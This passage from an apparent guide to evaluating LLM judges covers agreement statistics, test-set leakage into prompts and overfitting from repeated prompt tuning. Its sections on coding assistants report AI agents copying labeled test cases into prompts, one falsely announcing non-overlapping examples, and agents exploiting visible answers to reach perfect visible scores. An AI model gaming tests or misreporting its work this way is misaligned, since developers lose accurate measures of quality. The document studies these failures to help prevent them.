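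This uncertainty carries over to the assistant's pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 92 percent of a large batch of new conversations and raises no false alarms. The Rogan-Gladen correction then gives a pass rate of 90 percent if the judge's catch rate is 80 percent, but 71 percent if its catch rate is 28 percent. The shop therefore can't tell whether its assistant makes forbidden promises in 10 percent of conversations or in more than 25 percent, however many new conversations the judge grades. Only more expert-labeled failures can narrow that range.

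*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) likewise recommends reporting how often a judge wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects, measured against human labels, to show where it errs. The shop should also give the counts next to each rate, such as "caught 4 of 5" beside "80 percent", so readers can see how few cases the rate is based on.

### Agreement corrected for chance

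Teams that want a single number often use Cohen's kappa, which was 0.88 for the shop's judge. Its formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Of the shop's 83.6 percent chance agreement, 82.8 percentage points come from conversations that both graders would pass by chance (0.90 × 0.92). The program that passes everything has a chance agreement of 90 percent, the same as its observed agreement, so its kappa is zero.

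Kappa also makes results from different tests easier to compare. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two people judged whether 50 answers expressed appropriate uncertainty. They agreed on 47, two fewer than the shop's judge and expert, but their kappa was also 0.88 because their verdicts were more evenly split between the two classes. Chance would have produced agreement only about half the time. When chance agreement is low, kappa can be almost as high as a very high agreement rate. In *SciIntBench* (2026), two AI judges agreed on 96.3 percent of about 20,500 responses, with a kappa of 0.94.

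With 50 cases, kappa is as uncertain as the numbers used to calculate it. When the medical evaluation added a third rater, kappa across all three was 0.64, with a 95 percent interval from 0.47 to 0.79.

A bigger problem is that kappa depends on how common failures are. Take a judge with a catch rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, and change only the share of conversations that contain a failure:

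| Conversations with a failure | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89.0% | 0.78 |
| 10% | 96.2% | 0.79 |
| 1% | 97.8% | 0.41 |

The judge is equally good in all three rows, but in the last one its raw agreement is the highest and its kappa the lowest. Kappa drops because, when only 1 percent of conversations contain a failure, most of the judge's "fail" verdicts are wrong. Out of 1,000 conversations, it catches 8 of the 10 failures but also wrongly fails about 20 good ones. This matters to someone who has to read those verdicts, but the lower kappa could mislead someone checking whether the judge has become worse since last month, when failures were more common.

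Kappa can give absurd results when failures are very rare. If the expert marks one conversation out of 50 as a failure and the judge marks a different one, they agree on 96 percent of the conversations, but kappa is slightly negative. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* works through similar cases from medical research. If the expert marks no failures, kappa is zero when the judge marks at least one and undefined when the judge marks none.

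*High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds that the problem tends to appear once one class makes up more than 60 percent of cases, and suggests using Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to imbalance. For testing a judge, AC1 is worse than kappa because its estimate of chance agreement stays low when nearly all verdicts are the same. It gives the shop's judge 0.98 and the program that passes everything 0.89. A team that reads those values on the usual scale for kappa would rate the program as excellent. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against reading AC1 this way, because its values aren't comparable to kappa's.

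Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a simpler measure for choosing between judges. Youden's J is the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.80 for the shop's judge and zero for a program that passes everything. It doesn't depend on how common failures are. It also has a practical meaning, because the share of outputs a judge fails is:

measured failure rate = false-alarm rate + J × true failure rate

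If J is 0.80 and a new version of the assistant lowers the share of conversations with forbidden promises by 10 percentage points, the judge will show a drop of 8 points. If J were zero, it would show no drop. Balanced accuracy, the average of the catch rate and the share of good outputs the judge passes, ranks judges in the same order as J. It is 90 percent for the shop's judge and 50 percent for the program. But both measures are uncertain because they depend on the catch rate, which the shop still estimates from five conversations.

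### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 models from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments the models made on three public benchmarks. The newest models dated from early 2026 and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off or limited. On MT-Bench, where a judge reads two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie, raw agreement with people was between 79 and 85 percent. Kappa was between 0.38 and 0.51, which was 34 to 41 percentage points below raw agreement for every judge.

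Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. Norman and colleagues say that a judge with 85 percent agreement has a kappa of about 0.48 because chance agreement is about one third, but those figures give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from comparisons that people called ties, which the raw agreement excludes and kappa appears to include.

Older results on the same benchmark support this explanation. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced MT-Bench, reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with people 85 percent of the time without ties and 66 percent with them. If 66 percent is the observed agreement and one third is the chance agreement, kappa is 0.49, almost the same as in the audit. Including ties accounts for about 19 of the 36 points between 85 percent and 0.49, and correcting for chance accounts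 for about 17.

The audit's results on RewardBench, where a judge chooses between a better and a worse answer, are closer to the shop's situation. The average gap there was only about 10 points, and it was 6 points for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed with the labels 95.6 percent of the time. When two classes are equally common, chance agreement is 50 percent, and an agreement rate of 98 percent becomes a kappa of 0.96. The shop's 98 percent becomes only 0.88, because its failures are rare and chance agreement is therefore high. Balanced labels lower chance agreement, although Norman and colleagues write that they raise it. A team should calculate kappa from its own table rather than subtract 34 to 41 points from its score.

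The audit is more useful as a warning against relying on someone else's test of a judge. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 by kappa on MT-Bench, which measures human preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, which has objectively correct answers. A shop that chose it for its MT-Bench result could find that it applies a written refund policy badly.

A judge's consistency can't replace human labels either. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, with a reliability of 0.99 across repeated runs, but it also had the strongest tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt. The shop's judge scores one conversation at a time, so it can't make that mistake, but it could misread the same clause of the refund policy on every run.

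## How test cases and their answers get into prompts

Confidence intervals assume the judge had no access to the answers. If the judge's prompt contains some of the expert's verdicts, the judge can repeat them, and its score mixes cases whose answers it was given with cases it had to work out.

### How much a leak raises the score

Let f be the share of test cases whose answers have leaked, and a the judge's true accuracy. If the judge always gets the leaked cases right, then:

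observed score = f + (1 − f) × a

| True accuracy | Score if 20% of cases leak | Leak needed for a score of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76% | 93% |
| 80% | 84% | 90% |
| 90% | 92% | 80% |
| 94% | 95.2% | 67% |

Small leaks therefore don't produce suspicious scores. If a judge should score 80 percent on 50 conversations but scores 84, it has got only two more right, which could easily be luck. But even a small leak distorts comparisons between prompts. If two prompts have true accuracies of 80 and 90 percent, and the same half of the test has leaked into both, they score 90 and 95, so the difference between them shrinks from 10 points to 5.

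The formula treats the leaked cases as an ordinary sample of the test. In practice people tend to copy the cases that the system got wrong, because those are the ones they want to fix, and a leaked case raises the score only if the system would otherwise have failed it. So, more generally:

observed score = a + share of cases that leaked and that the judge would otherwise get wrong

If a judge with a true accuracy of 80 percent would otherwise get every leaked case wrong, leaking 18 percent of the test cases is enough to raise its score to 98 percent.

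The shop's own result could come from an even smaller leak, of just 8 percent of the conversations. A judge that passes every conversation agrees with the expert on 45 of 50. If someone adds four of the five forbidden promises to its prompt, marked as failures, and the judge then fails only those four, it scores 98 percent, with a catch rate of 80 percent and no false alarms, exactly as in the shop's table. This judge would still miss every forbidden promise in new conversations.

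When leakage causes a near-perfect score, either nearly the whole test has leaked, the leak is concentrated in the hard cases, or someone has put a rule into the prompt that happens to fit all the hard cases.

### Test cases pasted in as examples

The simplest leak is a test case that someone has copied into the prompt as a few-shot example:

```
Fail the conversation if the assistant promises a refund
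that the policy forbids.

Example 3
A customer wants to return a jacket from the final sale.
The assistant promises the money back within five days.
Verdict: fail
```

If the jacket conversation is also in the test set, the judge receives it twice in the same request, once with the expert's verdict attached. The judge can then answer correctly without applying the refund policy.

To measure how strongly models copy labels from the prompt, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, asked two small models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, whether product reviews were positive or negative, and put each test review into the prompt as a solved example. When the example had the right label, GPT-J repeated it 90.8 percent of the time and GPT-NeoX 94.2 percent. When the label was wrong, they still repeated it 73.9 and 81.7 percent of the time. For comparison, GPT-J got 84.4 percent of these reviews right in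 the main experiments, where the examples were other reviews chosen at random.

These models are far weaker than current ones, and no one seems to have repeated the test on newer models. A current model might copy labels more reliably, or it might reject those that contradict the policy in its prompt. If it copies them, it will reproduce the expert's mistakes along with her correct verdicts, so a leak can push an alignment score above the roughly 96 percent expected of a faultless judge.

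Only practitioners' accounts describe how this happens inside a company. *The Eval Set Your Prompt Engineers Turned Into Production Few-Shots*, a blog essay, describes a team whose scores rose for three sprints, by as much as 12 points on the cases its support staff had picked from the worst tickets. The prompt engineers had found the evaluation team's best examples in the shared code repository and pasted them into the product's prompt. Then a customer asked something unlike any test case and got a worse answer than the product would have given six months earlier. The essay explains, convincingly even without measurements, that both teams collect carefully chosen inputs with ideal answers, so their files look alike, and nobody had told the engineers which files not to use.

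Advice on choosing examples can add to the temptation to use test cases. In *Standout Ideas from Lesson 4 and Chapter 5 of the Course Reader*, a set of notes from Husain and Shankar's course, Bakshi (2025) recommends showing a judge difficult cases, since it already handles the easy ones. The most obvious source of difficult cases is the tests the judge has just failed. Bakshi also warns against using test cases as examples, and *Validate Evaluator* describes using either test or development cases as data leakage. A leaked development case doesn't affect the final test score, but it makes the development score useless for choosing between prompts.

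### An example store filled from the test file

Some products choose their few-shot examples at run time. For each new input, the software searches a store of solved cases and puts the closest matches into the prompt:

```
Here are the three past conversations most similar to this one,
with the expert's verdicts:
{closest matches in labeled_conversations.csv}
```

This often works well, and it isn't leakage in itself, because the judge can also look up old conversations when it grades live ones. It becomes leakage if the test reads its cases from the same file. The closest match to a test conversation is then the conversation itself, and the software gives the judge that conversation's verdict. Unlike a few pasted examples, this leaks the whole test, so f is 100 percent and the score depends only on how reliably the judge copies the verdicts.

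*The Eval Set That Started Leaking Into Your Prompt*, another blog essay, describes how a team can leak its test set into its prompt within a year. In the first quarter, the team writes 200 labeled examples and tests its prompt on them. In the second, someone adds a search that puts similar examples into the prompt, drawing them from the team's only labeled file. In the third, the team adds more examples to improve the search, which also enlarges the test. By the fourth, the score has risen four quarters in a row, but user satisfaction hasn't changed. The essay gives no accuracy figures, so it shows only that the mistake is easy to make. The mistake is also easy to overlook, because the saved prompt template contains a placeholder instead of the leaked examples.

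Removing the exact match from the search results may not stop the leak. Lyu and colleagues also filled prompts with the labeled reviews most similar to each test review. Randomizing the labels hurt accuracy much more with these examples than with randomly selected ones, which suggests that the models were copying labels from close matches as well as identical ones.

*ThinkRetrieve* (2026), a method that looks up worked reasoning for similar math problems, therefore removed near-copies of the test questions from its store. It removed everything that scored above 0.90 on a similarity scale where 1 means practically identical. The closest remaining match scored 0.898, which confirms that the filter worked. But the cutoff was a judgment call, and the average test question still had a neighbor at about 0.85. Whether such a neighbor reveals the answer depends on the task. Two math problems can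 share a method and have different answers, whereas two complaints about final-sale jackets probably get the same verdict.

### Rules written from test failures

A prompt can absorb a test case without containing any of its text. Suppose the judge passed a conversation in which the assistant promised a refund for a lamp that had arrived with a cracked shade, although the policy offers only a replacement. Someone on the team reads the failed test and adds a line:

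```
If a customer reports a cracked lampshade, fail any promise of a refund.
```

The judge now gets that conversation right, but the added line gives it no general rule about broken mugs. A better line would be "The shop replaces damaged goods and does not refund them," which states the policy and should help with many new conversations. But either line raises the test score by exactly one case, so nobody can tell from the score which kind the team wrote.

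Writing such rules is a normal part of building a judge, as long as the failures come from the development set. A team that wants to improve the judge after the final test has to go back to development with new cases.

A rule can inflate a score more than a pasted case can, because it can cover many cases at once. Suppose one colleague wrote all the forbidden promises in the shop's test, and the assistant offers the refund "as a one-time courtesy" in each one. A rule in the judge's prompt to fail any conversation with that phrase would catch them all. A separate test set by the same colleague wouldn't expose the problem, because the rule would work well there too.

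*JAMS* (2026) reports a case of this kind, although a coding agent wrote the rules. The researchers let the agent rewrite a program that used a language model to answer questions, and kept the versions that did best on held-out cases. For a household-control task whose inputs all had the same structure, the agent wrote rules that read the request and the device states directly. The rules got 96.9 percent of the held-out cases exactly right without calling the model. On a benchmark the agent hadn't worked with, none of the rules applied.

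No one seems to have measured, under controlled conditions, how much a score rises when people read test failures and write prompt rules based on them. The case against this practice rests on practitioners' experience and on the long-standing machine learning rule against looking closely at test data early on.

### Coding assistants that can see the test

Many developers now ask a coding assistant to improve their prompts. A request for the refund judge might read:

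```
The judge's prompt is in judge.txt and the test is in test_set.json.
It gets 40 of 50 right. Add ten more varied examples to the prompt.
```

The assistant needs examples of difficult refund conversations, and the test file contains 50 conversations with the correct verdicts. The assistant can copy some of them, or change a few words so that the copies are harder to spot.

In August 2026, a developer who had caught an assistant putting test cases into a prompt ran a small experiment. The developer gave four models a short prompt for a spam classifier, which already contained a few examples, and a test set of 20 labeled messages. The developer told the models that the classifier scored only about 75 percent and did worst on unusual messages, and asked for about ten more diverse examples unlike the existing ones. Each model got this request 20 times. After every reply, the developer sent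 a second message saying that some examples looked identical to test cases, which would inflate the score, and asking for new ones.

| Model | Runs that copied test messages | Copying runs that disclosed it | Copying runs that copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 | 0 | 4 |

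The counts include two near-identical copies by Gemini. When Gemini disclosed that it had copied, it presented this as a legitimate technique. In one of the runs where the model copied again, it agreed with the complaint and announced ten new examples that didn't overlap with the test, but listed test messages instead. Claude Sonnet 5 copied nothing word for word, but some of its examples followed the test messages' templates closely.

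GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 did not object when they received the same complaint, even though they had copied nothing. An assistant's apology for copying test cases is therefore poor evidence that it copied them.

The experiment covers one task and four relatively cheap models, and with 20 runs each, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 14 percent. The developer didn't run the classifier with the new prompts, so the effect on the score is unknown. At 75 percent, the classifier gets about five of the 20 messages wrong. If an assistant copied ten messages at random and the classifier then got all ten right, the score would rise to about 88 percent on average. If the ten included all five failures, it would rise to 100 percent.

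Assistants may behave worse when they work in a loop with a score to beat. In *Chasing the Public Score*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 to write programs that predict people's income from census data. The agents had 600 training cases and 200 evaluation cases with the answers included, and the researchers kept another 200 cases hidden. After each attempt, a scripted user reported the score and asked for a better one. In all ten runs, the score on the visible cases reached 100 percent, while accuracy on the hidden cases stayed near 81 percent. This is the mixture formula with f at 100 percent. On average, GPT-5.4 first used the answers in round 1.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in round 3.6.

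Chen and colleagues then ran 13 agents on 34 machine-learning tasks. The agents exploited the visible answers in 403 of 1,326 runs, usually by copying them into their predictions or training on them. More capable agents did so more often. In the most extreme example, a task to locate characters in images of old Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 scored a perfect 1.00 on the visible cases and 0.00 on the hidden ones.

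These agents were editing model code, and the instructions in the income task told them that the evaluation file contained the answers but didn't forbid the agents to use them. Agents may exploit answers much less often when a developer asks just once for a better prompt. When the scripted user pushed hard, 75 percent of runs had exploited the answers by round five, compared with 25 percent when the user was encouraging.

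An explicit prohibition helped most. With the standard instructions, the agent exploited the answers in all 12 runs. When the instructions only asked it to treat the labels as held-out test data, it did so in nine of 12. When they forbade using the labels for training, tuning or direct prediction, it did so in one of 12. With only 12 runs per version, the true rate under a ban could still be well above one in 12.

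*Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an agent for improving prompts whose instructions forbid it to put test inputs, expected outputs, or real order and tracking numbers into a prompt. It has to make up any examples it needs. Before saving a new prompt, the agent must check it for text copied word for word, though this check would miss a paraphrase. The agent is also told to concentrate on the lowest-scoring cases and compare its outputs with the expected ones, so it sees the answers, and only the ban keeps them out of the prompt. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) adds that automatic prompt optimizers have more chances to write answers into a prompt when the same few names keep recurring, as the products in a small shop's catalog would.

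Even if the test file is hidden, an agent can get the answers from the test's output. In the first study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents improved a program that works on recordings of Quran recitation, and the report of failed cases printed the expected answers. For the second study, the researchers removed the answers from the report and scored the final programs on 107 recordings that the agents never saw. A failure report for the refund judge would also leak answers if it printed "conversation 31: expected fail, got pass," because an agent can turn that line into an example or a rule. *AI Evals* also advises keeping a separate test set outside any automated optimization. A separate set protects the final score even if the agent ignores a ban, although the agent can still spoil the development set.

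### Near-copies and related conversations on both sides of the split

A team can keep its training, development and test sets in separate files and still leak answers between them if it assigned related cases to different sets:

| Set | Customer | Conversation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2207 | Asks to return a final-sale jacket; the assistant promises a refund | fail |
| Test | 2207 | Asks when the jacket refund will arrive; the assistant says Friday | fail |

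If the first conversation is used as a few-shot example, the judge can recognize the customer, the jacket and the promise in the second. It can then give the right verdict without checking whether the policy allows the refund. Related conversations within the test set make the score less certain. If they are divided between the prompt and the test set, they also make the score too high.

The usual cause of this leakage is a random split of individual rows. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), a study of software that rewrites AI-edited text in a user's own style, each original paragraph produced several rows with the same correct answer. A random split would have put some versions of a paragraph in training and others in the test, so the researchers kept all versions of each paragraph in the same set. The shop could likewise keep all of each customer's rows in the same set.

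Exact copies are common in some collections of conversations and absent from others. *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting* (2026) checked four widely used collections and found that 134 of the 1,000 test dialogues in DailyDialog were identical to training dialogues. The other three collections had one duplicate in total. If a system with a true accuracy of 80 percent got every duplicate in DailyDialog right, it would score 82.7 percent.

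Real chat logs also contain large groups of near-duplicates. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) found one prompt template in as many as 81,196 conversations in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. The study removed the near-duplicates and then split the remaining 384,336 conversations by user. A shop whose website offers customers a ready-made message such as "I want to return order number …" will have the same problem on a smaller scale.

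*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026), which comes closest to measuring the effect, tests detectors of false answers from language models on a set that contains several questions about each of many scientists. One detector scored 0.765 when all the questions about a scientist were on the same side of the split between training and test data, and 0.904 when the questions were split at random, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Another detector rose only from 0.908 to 0.917. A second difference between the two tests may explain part of the larger gap. These detectors were trained classifiers, which learn from every training case, whereas a judge's prompt usually contains only a few cases. A judge that searches a large example store is more like these detectors.

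The number of published results with this fault is hard to estimate. *The Neighbour's Label* (2026) looked at 78 studies of systems that predict the next step in a dialogue. Four definitely split their data by individual message or short stretch of dialogue instead of by whole dialogue, and another 22 didn't make clear which unit they used. A poor split doesn't prove that a score is too high, because the system may have gained nothing from the related cases.

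*The Neighbour's Label* also covers a variant in which a judge that grades one message at a time receives the verdicts on earlier messages in the same conversation. If those verdicts come from the expert, they are a leak unless an expert will also label live conversations as they happen. The test should supply the judge's own earlier verdicts instead.

### Inputs that carry the answer

Sometimes the answer is part of the test case itself. A record from the shop's system might look like this:

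```
file: fail_017.json
conversation: (full text)
status: refund reversed by supervisor
reviewer_note: final-sale item, should not have been promised
```

If the test software sends the judge the whole record, three of the four fields reveal the verdict. The status field is the easiest to miss because it comes from the shop's ordinary records. A supervisor filled it in after the conversation, so a judge that checks conversations as they end won't have it. If the judge will only review cases a week later, when the status is already there, it can legitimately use that field.

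The order of the cases can also leak the answers. If the software sends all 50 conversations in one request, with the five failures first, the judge may pick up the pattern. Sending them one at a time prevents this. A similar leak occurred in the KDD Cup 2008, where patient numbers predicted cancer. No one seems to have measured how much a revealing file name or order raises a language-model judge's score.

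An input can also point to an answer without containing it. *REAP* (2026) turns programmers' real requests into tests for coding agents. Some requests named the code change that had solved the problem, as in "address the CI failure on diff D123," and the agent could look that change up in the company's systems. Similarly, a judge with access to a shop's support records could use a ticket number in a refund conversation to look up the answer.

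Two research teams have described how answers reached their prompts through ordinary test software. Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, tested whether AI agents recover better from a rejected request when the error message includes structured suggestions for fixing the request. The agents were converting recipes, and in an early version plain-English error messages did about as well as the suggestions. The plain messages already contained the fix, such as the exact brand of flour to use. The test software was also copying a field called "success_criteria", a reminder for the researchers, into every prompt. In one task, that field named the ingredient the agent was supposed to choose.

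After Canedo and Chethan removed both leaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 60 percent of tasks with plain messages and 97 percent with suggestions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 47 and 87 percent, respectively. The leaks had hidden the large difference between the two conditions because a system that does badly without the answers gains more from having them, as the mixture formula would predict.

Canedo and Chethan repeated the experiment with a made-up service for refunds and disputes, and the agents given structured suggestions completed all 90 tasks. The suggestions tell the agent almost exactly what to do. This is legitimate because the experiment tests a service designed to provide them, but it would be a leak if the real service didn't. Canedo and Chethan still advise treating the 100 percent score with suspicion, because the same people wrote both the refund rules and the method tested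 on them.

Ye and Lin (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, had agents look up 25 values in the datasheets of electronic components. Late in development, a code review found that the software had been sending the agent the entire test record, including the correct value, the passage it came from, and how far off an answer could be and still pass. The people who prepared the test had also paraphrased many of the answers in a free-text description field. Ye and Lin rewrote the descriptions and changed the software to send only fields on an approved list, so new fields are left out of the prompt by default.

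Ye and Lin then ran everything again. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 still found all 25 values in each of three runs, so both models could do the task without the leaked answers. However, Ye and Lin had settled the grading rules while the answers were still leaking, and they can't rule out that the leaked runs influenced those rules. A second person therefore worked out the required answers from the datasheets without seeing the original answers. After allowing for differences in notation, the second person's numbers matched the originals on 21 of the 23 values that this person answered.

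## How repeated tuning fits a prompt to its test set

A test set can become unreliable even if nobody copies a case from it. If the shop's team keeps choosing between wordings of the judge's prompt by their scores on the same 50 conversations, it overfits the prompt to those conversations, just as it would to a development set. The winning prompt's score is then too high, because the prompt won partly by luck. This kind of overfitting is called adaptive overfitting because each attempt builds on the scores of earlier ones.

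### The best of 20 equal prompts

Suppose a team writes 20 prompts, each with a true accuracy of 80 percent, and scores them all on the same 30 cases. On average, a prompt gets 24 right, and each prompt has a 4.4 percent chance of getting 28 or more. If the prompts make their errors independently, the chance that at least one of them gets 28 or more is 1 − 0.956²⁰, or 59 percent. The most likely top score is 28 out of 30, or 93 percent. With that score, the team would report an improvement of 13 points, although the winning prompt would still be wrong on a fifth of new cases.

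Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns researchers about it in the same situation as the shop's, where someone compares several prompts by their agreement with human labels and reports the highest figure.

The size of the effect depends much more on the number of cases than on the number of prompts. For prompts with a true accuracy of 80 percent and independent errors, the average top score is:

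| Prompts tried | 30 cases | 50 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 88% | 86% | 81% |
| 20 | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| 100 | 96% | 93% | 83% |

A rough formula gives similar results for other accuracies:

inflation of the top score ≈ c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the true accuracy, n is the number of cases, and c is the expected number of standard errors between the top score and the average. The value of c is 1.0 for 4 prompts, 1.9 for 20 and 2.5 for 100. *The Price of Choosing Examples* (Li and Long, 2026) uses √(2 ln M) for c, where M is the number of prompts. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) points out that this approximation works only when M is large. For 20 prompts on 30 cases, the approximation would give a top score of 98 percent.

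### Why real prompts inflate the score less

Twenty versions of one prompt, run on the same model, mostly get the same easy cases right and the same hard cases wrong, so their errors aren't independent. Choosing between them can fit the prompt to the test set only on the cases where they differ.

Suppose every prompt gets the same 21 of the 30 cases right and the same three wrong, and has an even chance of getting each of the other six right. Each prompt still averages 24 right, or 80 percent. But the best score among 20 prompts now averages 87 percent instead of 92, and no prompt can score above 90.

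Hu and Tang measured this overlap in experiments where small Qwen models, made by Alibaba, repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software compared each with the current prompt. Between 40 and 56 percent of the random error in a rewrite's measured gain was common to all four, so it couldn't affect which one won. The remaining error still greatly inflated the winner's measured advantage on small sets. With 16 cases, only 1 to 51 percent of the winner's measured advantage over the average rewrite was real.

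Scores can be inaccurate even when all versions share the same errors. If the 30 cases happen to be easy, every version scores too high. This uncertainty comes from the small sample and is separate from any inflation caused by choosing among versions.

### Climbing a leaderboard without reading the data

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt showed how far scores alone can take someone who knows nothing about the task. The demonstration imitates a contest on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. Entrants submit answers to cases whose labels they can't see, and a public leaderboard shows how well they did on some of those cases. Kaggle decides the final ranking on the others. If every answer is yes or no, an entrant can climb the leaderboard in three steps:

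1. Submit many lists of random answers. Each gets about half of the cases right, and some get slightly more by luck.
2. Discard every list that scores 50 percent or less.
3. For each case, submit the answer that most of the remaining lists gave.

With 4,000 cases on the leaderboard, a surviving list is right only about 50.6 percent of the time. But the majority vote adds up these small advantages while the errors largely cancel out, so the public score keeps rising as the entrant submits more lists. The combined list still does no better than chance on the final cases.

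The trick works much faster on a small test. On the shop's 50 conversations, a surviving list would match about 56 percent of the expert's verdicts. After 500 lists, the majority vote would match about 97 percent of them, even though nobody had read a conversation or the refund policy.

Hardt also adapted the method to the Heritage Health Prize, a Kaggle contest with a $3 million prize pool. The contest's labels were still secret, so Hardt simulated them. In the simulation, an entrant rose from around 150th place on the public leaderboard to around sixth after about 700 submissions, close to the 671 that one real team had made.

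A team that keeps a new wording because the score went up is doing the same thing as in the second step, except that its changes are usually sensible rather than decided by coin tosses. Some of the gain is therefore real, but the team can't tell how much from the score.

### A held-out set that answers sparingly

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the reusable holdout, a way to consult the same held-out data many times. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, appears in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). The team can study its development set freely, but only a program can read the held-out set.

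When the team submits a prompt, the program compares the prompt's scores on the development and held-out sets. If they are close, the program returns the development score, which the team already knew. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the program stops returning scores. With a threshold of 5 points, a prompt that scores 90 percent on the development set and 88 on the held-out set would get 90 back. If it scored 78 on the held-out set, the program might return 79, and the team would know that the prompt had overfitted.

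The team learns little about the held-out cases this way, so it can't easily fit a prompt to them. Li and Long describe a related leaderboard method by Avrim Blum and Hardt that releases a new score only when it is a significant improvement.

Both ideas suit large test sets. On 50 cases, chance typically moves a score of 80 percent by 5 or 6 points. Noise large enough to hide that variation would also hide most improvements from a new prompt.

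### Automated prompt optimizers

A prompt optimizer is a program that writes and tests prompts automatically, so it can make hundreds of choices in an afternoon. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced one that learns from written feedback as well as scores. It divides its cases into a feedback set and a selection set, and then repeats these steps:

1. GEPA picks an existing prompt and runs it on a few feedback cases.
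2. A language model reads the prompt, the full record of each run, the scores and any comments from the grader, such as a compiler's error message or a requirement that the answer missed. It then rewrites the prompt.
3. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same few cases. If the score improves, it also scores the prompt on the whole selection set.

GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection set. For the refund judge, a comment that the judge overlooked the final-sale clause would give the model much more information than a score of "40 of 50".

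In GEPA, the model that rewrites the prompts can read the feedback cases and their answers, but it can't read the selection cases, so it can't copy them. GEPA uses the selection cases only for their scores, but it relies on those scores heavily. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, it picks its starting points from prompts that did best on at least one selection case, so even a lucky result on a single case can influence which prompts it develops further.

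Agrawal and colleagues measured the final prompts on separate test sets and found large real gains. They also report a smaller gap between validation and test scores than earlier work had found for optimized instructions. Papers from 2026 show how large the gap can get when the selection set is small. Hu and Tang ran GEPA with 16 selection cases and scored the resulting prompts on 600 others. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* used GEPA with 24 selection cases and 500 test cases. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) tested their own optimizer on several tasks, including deciding whether a statement counts as hearsay in court.

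| Study and task | Cases used to choose the prompt | Gain on those cases | Gain on unseen cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and Tang, sorting questions by type | 16 | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Hu and Tang, sorting bank customers' requests | 16 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Hu and Tang, school mathematics | 16 | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, reports with citations | 24 | 20.2 points | 7.9 points |
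| Mitra and Mahmud, hearsay (GPT-4.1 Mini) | 25 | 20.0 points | 2.0 points |

For hearsay, accuracy on the 25 selection cases rose from 76 to 96 percent, which would have looked like a near-perfect score, but the number of correct answers on the 49 test cases rose only from 35 to 36. The new prompt fixed seven test cases and broke six others. This gap between selection and test gains was unusually large. Across 17 runs in which Mitra and Mahmud's optimizer changed the prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on the selection cases and 5.2 on the test cases. Their optimizer also reads some of the selection cases from the second round on, so the gap may come partly from rules it wrote to fit those cases.

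In a separate trial, Mitra and Mahmud let an earlier version of the optimizer read the test cases. It scored 95.3 percent on them, compared with 73.4 percent when they were hidden.

The research agent's inflated score seems to come from lucky selection rather than memorized answers. Nearly half of its winning prompt consisted of training questions with their answers, but these were of little use on the selection cases, which covered different topics. They didn't even help on the 24 training questions, where the new prompt gained 9.0 points, about as much as on unseen topics. The paper attributes the gap to choosing among prompts using few cases and an inconsistent judge. When the researchers repeated the search, the gap ranged from 3.4 to 16.0 points.

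A small development set can also hide a real difference. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts tied at 16 of 24 development cases, but their scores differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out cases.

A prompt's text can show signs of overfitting. *TextReg* (2026) observes that overfitted prompts often grow longer and collect narrow instructions that fit particular examples. A long prompt isn't proof of overfitting, since a detailed refund policy may need many rules.

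A stricter rule for accepting changes may not solve the problem. Hu and Tang tried several, including a statistical significance test, and none reliably produced better final prompts than keeping whichever prompt scored highest. The significance test rejected many real improvements. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused cases removed the average bias from the reported gain, but a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

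### Why famous benchmarks wore out so slowly

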